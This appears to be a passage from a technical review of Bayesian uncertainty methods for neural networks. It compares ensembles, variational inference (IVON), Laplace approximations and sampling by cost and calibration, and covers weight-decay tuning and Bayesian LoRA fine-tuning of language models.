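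Other agents explore because they earn a bonus for visiting places where they expect to learn something. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that a bonus based on epistemic uncertainty falls to zero once the agent is certain enough about its environment. A bonus for prediction error may never fade where outcomes are random. The paper approximates the epistemic bonus with deep ensembles, among other models. If all members of an ensemble agree about a place the agent has never visited, the bonus there is zero from the start, so the agent has no incentive to explore it.

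### Bayesian optimisation

Engineers use Bayesian optimisation to find the best setting when tests are expensive, for example the best recipe for a material that soaks up oil spills. A surrogate model predicts the result of each untested setting and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. A rule then picks the next setting to test, often the one with the highest expected improvement over the best result so far.

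Suppose the best result so far is 10 and the surrogate predicts 9 for an untested setting. If the prediction's standard deviation is 1, the expected improvement is 0.08. If it is 0.2, the expected improvement is about 0.00000001, and the search will practically never test that setting. The standard deviation has to measure uncertainty about the true value, because measurement noise gives no reason to expect a better true value.

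The usual surrogate in Bayesian optimization is a Gaussian process. *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (Li, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) compared it with several kinds of neural network on synthetic functions and six practical problems, repeating each search ten times. Deep ensembles consistently did worse than the other surrogates on the synthetic functions, and on some functions their searches stopped improving well below the best value. Among networks with uncertainty over all their weights, HMC generally did best on both the synthetic and the practical problems.

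Li and colleagues also varied the Gaussian prior under HMC. A prior variance that was too small, which corresponds to strong weight decay, removed most of the uncertainty between data points. Larger prior variances tended to work better on three synthetic problems. In the study's other experiments, such settings usually had little effect on the final result.

The study does not show that a full posterior over a network's weights is necessary. Gaussian processes remained competitive on the standard problems, and no surrogate was best on every problem. Deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on top of an ordinary trained network, was also often competitive but performed poorly on some problems. Infinitely wide networks did best on problems with many inputs. They have an exact posterior and learn no features, which helps when there are only a few dozen or a few hundred results to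 learn from.

When Li and colleagues allowed many more tests per search, the deep ensembles improved greatly, which supports their explanation that scarce data caused the poor results.

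## Cost, tuning and current practice

Weight decay takes about one extra multiplication per weight at each training step and doesn't increase the size of the trained network or the time a prediction takes. Every method that gives a fuller account of uncertainty needs more training computation, more storage or more time per prediction, and most have more settings to tune.

### Computation and storage

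An ensemble of M networks takes M times the computation and storage of a single network. Variational inference with independent Gaussians stores a mean and a variance for each weight and averages the predictions of S sampled networks. A last-layer Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and makes one more pass through the data to build two matrices, one with a row for each feature that feeds the last layer and one with a row for each class. Recent samplers start a chain from each of M trained networks and keep S weight settings per chain.

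The table applies these formulas to a 50-layer residual network with 25.6 million weights, 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, assuming that one training run takes 100 hours.

| Method | Training | Numbers stored | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight-decayed network | C = 100 hours | d = 26 million | 1 |
| Ensemble, M = 5 | MC = 500 hours | Md = 128 million | M = 5 |
| Variational inference, S = 10 | 1.2C = 120 hours | 2d = 51 million | S = 10 |
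| Last-layer Laplace | C + one data pass = 101 hours | d + f² + k² = 31 million | 1 |
| Sampling, M = 5, S = 10 | 2MC = 1,000 hours | MSd = 1,280 million | MS = 50 |

The factor of 1.2 for variational inference is close to what Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) measured on language models with the optimiser IVON in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*. Older variational methods take longer to train. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that Bayes by Backprop takes 4.19 times as long as a MAP estimate. The sampling row assumes that a chain takes about as long as the training run before it. The long HMC run on CIFAR-10 made about 120,000 times as many passes through the data as training one ordinary network does.

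The Laplace approximation adds by far the least overhead, but only because it uses two small matrices in place of the full covariance. The full covariance of this network's two million last-layer weights would have about four trillion entries.

For a network in heavy use, the last column matters more than the first, because training happens once and every prediction requires the computation again. The problem is worse for generative models. An image generator that takes 50 steps per picture needs 50 passes, and an ensemble of ten needs 500. *Flowing with Confidence* gives this multiplication as the main reason to look for a method that needs only one run per picture. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, describes the same problem on small embedded processors. One remedy in the thesis computes a mean and a variance through each layer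 by formula instead of drawing samples, which made prediction faster by several orders of magnitude. Another shares one network among many last layers, and it gave the fastest predictions of the methods compared.

Sharing weights can remove the benefit of an ensemble. BatchEnsemble creates its members by rescaling one shared weight matrix in different ways. Gillis and Trappenberg, citing a 2026 study, report that these members compute nearly the same function.

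### The tuning of weight decay

Practitioners usually choose the weight decay coefficient λ by training with several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. With five candidate values, this takes 500 hours in the example above. Training an ensemble of five with the chosen value brings the total to 1,000 hours. Choosing λ by the performance of the whole ensemble requires training 25 networks, which takes 2,500 hours. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) describes tuning on a single network as the common practice and attributes it to simplicity and much lower computing time.

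To use a prior, the modeller must choose a distribution, a width and often a temperature. The effects of these choices on the network's functions are hard to predict, so the modeller has to search here too. In the comparison of four priors by Cheng and colleagues, Bayes by Backprop alone needed 72 training runs for each dataset and temperature, or 18 for each prior.

Choosing λ with a single network saves a lot of computation, but that λ may not suit an ensemble. For the reasons given in an earlier section, ensemble members should have weaker decay than a network that predicts alone. Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested this on four tasks, choosing λ by negative log-likelihood on validation data. The arrows in the table show how the ensemble's test scores changed when they chose λ for the ensemble instead of for one network.

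| Task | Members | Best λ, one network | Best λ, ensemble | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4 | 0.00075 | 0.00056 | 0.129 → 0.127 | 0.009 → 0.006 |
| Graphs | 4 | 0.0032 | 0.0027 | 0.443 → 0.435 | 0.034 → 0.034 |
| Tabular data | 8 | 0.000056 | 0.000018 | 0.084 → 0.083 | 0.001 → 0.004 |
| News articles | 8 | 0.000056 | 0.000056 | 0.232 → 0.232 | 0.020 → 0.020 |

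The best λ was lower for the ensemble than for the single network in three of the four tasks. The gains from retuning were small, which helps explain why people still reuse the single network's value. The results also fit badly with the idea that λ expresses a prior belief, because beliefs about the weights should not depend on how many networks someone plans to average. These networks were trained with stochastic gradient descent, so λ does convert to a prior variance, and for the tabular data the ensemble's prior was about three times as wide as the single network's.

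The tabular row also shows that a better likelihood can come with worse calibration, so even tuning λ for likelihood does not guarantee good calibration. Tuning it for accuracy is less reliable still, since Guo and co-authors' result implies that the chosen λ is usually too small for the best calibration of a single network.

The point at which training stops can also be matched to the ensemble with almost no extra effort. Fredsgaard and Schmidt trained without weight decay and stopped all members when the ensemble's validation score stopped improving, instead of stopping each member by its own score. The members trained longer, and the ensemble had lower error and better likelihood. Early stopping acts roughly like a penalty that weakens as training goes on, so this result agrees with the fall in the best λ.

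The second is the temperature that rescales the network's outputs. On CIFAR-10, fitting a separate temperature to each member improved the members' calibration but worsened the ensemble's. Fitting a single temperature to the averaged prediction usually worked better, although it harmed the graph network.

### Published settings and their Bayesian labels

Language-model developers commonly train with AdamW at λ = 0.1. The explanations for weight decay in earlier sections concern stable training and the effective learning rate. Recent work on uncertainty uses Bayesian terms more freely, but the values it uses often do not match the quantities those terms refer to.

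The "MAP" baseline of Samplawski and colleagues uses AdamW with a decay of 0.01. On OpenBookQA, a dataset of science questions with 4,957 training examples, the prior variance would be 1/(4,957 × 0.01) ≈ 0.02 if the decay acted as an L2 penalty on the average loss. BLoB, a variational method in the same benchmark, has a prior variance of 1, so the "MAP" network is not the mode of the posterior that BLoB approximates.

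Their runs, at 5,000 steps, are also too short for the decay to have much effect. At a learning rate of 0.0001, for example, a decay of 0.01 shrinks a weight that receives no gradient by only 0.5% over the whole run, which is in effect close to having no prior.

Cheng and colleagues likewise describe their baseline, stochastic gradient descent with weight decay, as a MAP approximation under a Gaussian prior. Fredsgaard and Schmidt treat weight decay as a regulariser, without reference to a prior.

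Weight decay coefficients that work as a real prior are far smaller than those in ordinary training recipes. In IVON, an optimiser from Shen and colleagues, the coefficient δ sets the prior, and the optimiser uses it to calculate how uncertain each weight is. They recommend 0.00001 for fine-tuning transformers and 0.000001 for pretraining them. The pretraining value is 100,000 times smaller than the usual 0.1 for AdamW. Their GPT-2 models trained on 49.2 billion tokens, so if every token counts as an example, this value gives the prior a standard deviation of 0.0045.

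### IVON

IVON, short for Improved Variational Online Newton, fits an independent Gaussian to each weight during ordinary training. Each weight has a mean m, a variance σ² and a running estimate h of the curvature of the loss. One step, leaving out small corrections, goes as follows:

1. Draw a weight w from the Gaussian with mean m and variance σ².
2. Compute the gradient g of the average loss at w, with one ordinary backward pass.
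3. Estimate the curvature as g(w − m)/σ², and update the running averages of g and h.
4. Move the mean: m ← m − α(g + δm)/(h + δ).
5. Set σ² = 1/(N(h + δ)), where N is the number of training examples.

Step 3 works because the gradient at a displaced weight is larger where the loss curves more. If the loss is quadratic with curvature h, the gradient is h(w − m) plus a constant, and the estimate averages exactly h. Older methods needed a separate gradient for each example, which roughly doubled the computation.

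Step 4 divides the pull towards zero by the same factor as the gradient, so the mean can settle only where the penalised loss, averaged over the Gaussian, has zero gradient. AdamW's update does not have this property. In step 5, a weight that the data do not constrain has curvature h = 0 and keeps the prior variance from the conversion formula, 1/(Nδ). With N = 50,000 and δ = 0.0005, its standard deviation is 0.2, compared with 0.044 for a weight with a curvature of 0.01.

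IVON's measured overhead over AdamW depends on the network. A small image classifier took 0.38 hours to train with either optimizer. A GPT-2 model with 125 million weights took 18.5 hours with IVON and 15.0 with AdamW. One with 355 million weights took 44.7 hours with IVON and 37.5 with AdamW, and IVON used 17% more memory. Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra sampling and unoptimised code account for the difference.

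On the largest GPT-2 model, with 773 million weights, IVON reached a validation perplexity of 12.6, compared with 13.0 for AdamW. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so the gain is about 0.03 nats per token. The comparison slightly favours IVON, because its settings came from a grid search on a smaller model, while AdamW's came from earlier work.

On ImageNet, with the 50-layer network from the cost table, IVON reached 77.5% accuracy and a negative log-likelihood of 0.869. Stochastic gradient descent reached 76.6% and 0.917, and AdamW reached 75.2% and 1.018. A single prediction with IVON's mean weights gave 77.3% and 0.884, so about two thirds of the likelihood gain over gradient descent comes from how the network is trained and the rest from averaging predictions over 64 samples.

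A smaller test on CIFAR-10 included ensembles:

| | Training runs | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 1 | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| IVON | 1 | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Ensemble, gradient descent | 5 | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 |
| Ensemble, IVON | 5 | 94.4% | 0.179 | 0.029 |

IVON achieves about three quarters of the ensemble's likelihood gain with a fifth of the training runs, but it averages more networks at prediction time than the ensemble's five. Combining the two methods also works well, except for calibration.

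Incomplete tuning may partly explain why IVON was among the weakest methods in the comparison by Cheng and colleagues. Their search left out two of its settings, the starting value of h and the effective number of examples that replaces N. Shen and colleagues warn that a bad choice of either can destabilise training or give poor results. They also found that IVON works badly with batch normalisation, which standard residual networks use. On very small fine-tuning sets, they raise the effective number of examples above N, which cools the posterior, so IVON still has a temperature to tune.

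### Bayesian fine-tuning of language models

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes Bayesian methods practical for large language models by reducing the number of weights that need training. It freezes each pretrained matrix W₀ and learns an update of the form W₀ + BA, where A and B are thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, A and B have a total of 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. Weight decay on A and B pulls the model towards its pretrained weights instead of towards zero.

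In the benchmark of Samplawski and colleagues, a typical fine-tuning run takes 5 to 20 minutes, so training ten adapters for an ensemble takes relatively little compute. The larger burden is at prediction, where each of the ten samples or ensemble members needs a full pass through the language model. These passes run one after another, so they take more time than a single pass but no more memory. The Laplace approximation was the exception, because its memory use grew steeply with model size.

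The newer Bayesian methods add little training time. In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) applied IVON to the adapters and found that it added 1.5 milliseconds to a 167-millisecond training step. *Bayesian-LoRA* reports 1.23 times the training time and 1.003 times the peak memory of a MAP estimate, and stores 4.9 million adapter parameters instead of 4.5 million. For an ensemble of three, it reports three times the training time and memory, though training the members one after another avoids the extra memory.

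Cong and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Llama model on six sets of commonsense questions. The scores are averages over the six.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | 0.187 | 1.74 |
| Laplace approximation | 79.2% | 0.082 | 0.55 |
| BLoB, mean weights | 80.1% | 0.109 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, 10 samples | 78.4% | 0.054 | 0.52 |
| IVON, mean weights | 80.8% | 0.133 | 0.80 |
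| IVON, 10 samples | 80.7% | 0.101 | 0.65 |

IVON is the most accurate, but BLoB and the Laplace approximation give better probability estimates. An earlier paper, *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2024), reported a larger accuracy gain over AdamW, 2.8 points, on a 7-billion-weight Llama model.

Part of IVON's advantage comes from pruning after training, which sets the 10% of adapter weights with the largest posterior variance to zero. Cong and colleagues found that this pruning clearly improves calibration, and that without it, averaging over samples helps much less on mathematical word problems. The pruned weights are the ones the data constrain least. Weight decay also sends such weights to zero if training lasts long enough, so the best-performing version of IVON resembles ordinary weight decay in this respect.

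They also cooled the posterior after training, which only requires rescaling the variances. On college-level science questions unlike the training data, dividing the variances by five raised accuracy from 41.8% to 42.9% and left calibration almost unchanged.

Cong and colleagues did not compare their method with temperature scaling, a baseline that is hard to beat. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes temperature scaling in a comparison on OpenBookQA and on yes-or-no questions about medical scans.

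| | Passes per prediction | Accuracy, science | Negative log-likelihood, science | Negative log-likelihood, scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 1 | 91.4% | 0.617 | 1.070 |
| Weight decay of 0.01 | 1 | 91.5% | 0.583 | 0.954 |
| No weight decay, temperature scaling | 1 | 91.4% | 0.293 | 0.278 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 10 | 91.6% | 0.459 | 0.660 |
| BLoB | 10 | 90.8% | 0.299 | 0.242 |
| Robust Langevin sampling | 10 | 92.1% | 0.264 | 0.254 |

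Weight decay makes little difference, as expected from its tiny cumulative effect over 5,000 steps. With 500 test questions, the accuracies are too close to rank the methods. Temperature scaling improves the likelihood far more than the ensemble does, so most of the ordinary model's poor likelihood comes from general overconfidence. Rescaling the ensemble's predictions as well might have put it ahead, but the comparison did not include this.

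The sampler in the last row has the best likelihood on the science questions. It adds noise to AdamW's updates and uses a gradient estimate that resists outliers. The paper's convergence theorems cover a different step-size rule.

Samplawski and colleagues conclude that, for anyone who mainly wants calibrated probabilities, collecting a validation set and fitting a temperature is probably simpler than Bayesian fine-tuning. The case for the Bayesian methods was clearer where data were scarce. On a commonsense task with nested training sets, they had better uncertainty scores than ordinary fine-tuning on the small sets, and the scores of all methods converged as the sets grew.

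In an active-learning test that added ten labels per round, every Bayesian method except the Laplace approximation had a better likelihood than ordinary fine-tuning, with or without weight decay. The ensemble was among the strongest methods. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that the Laplace method estimates the curvature poorly from so few examples.
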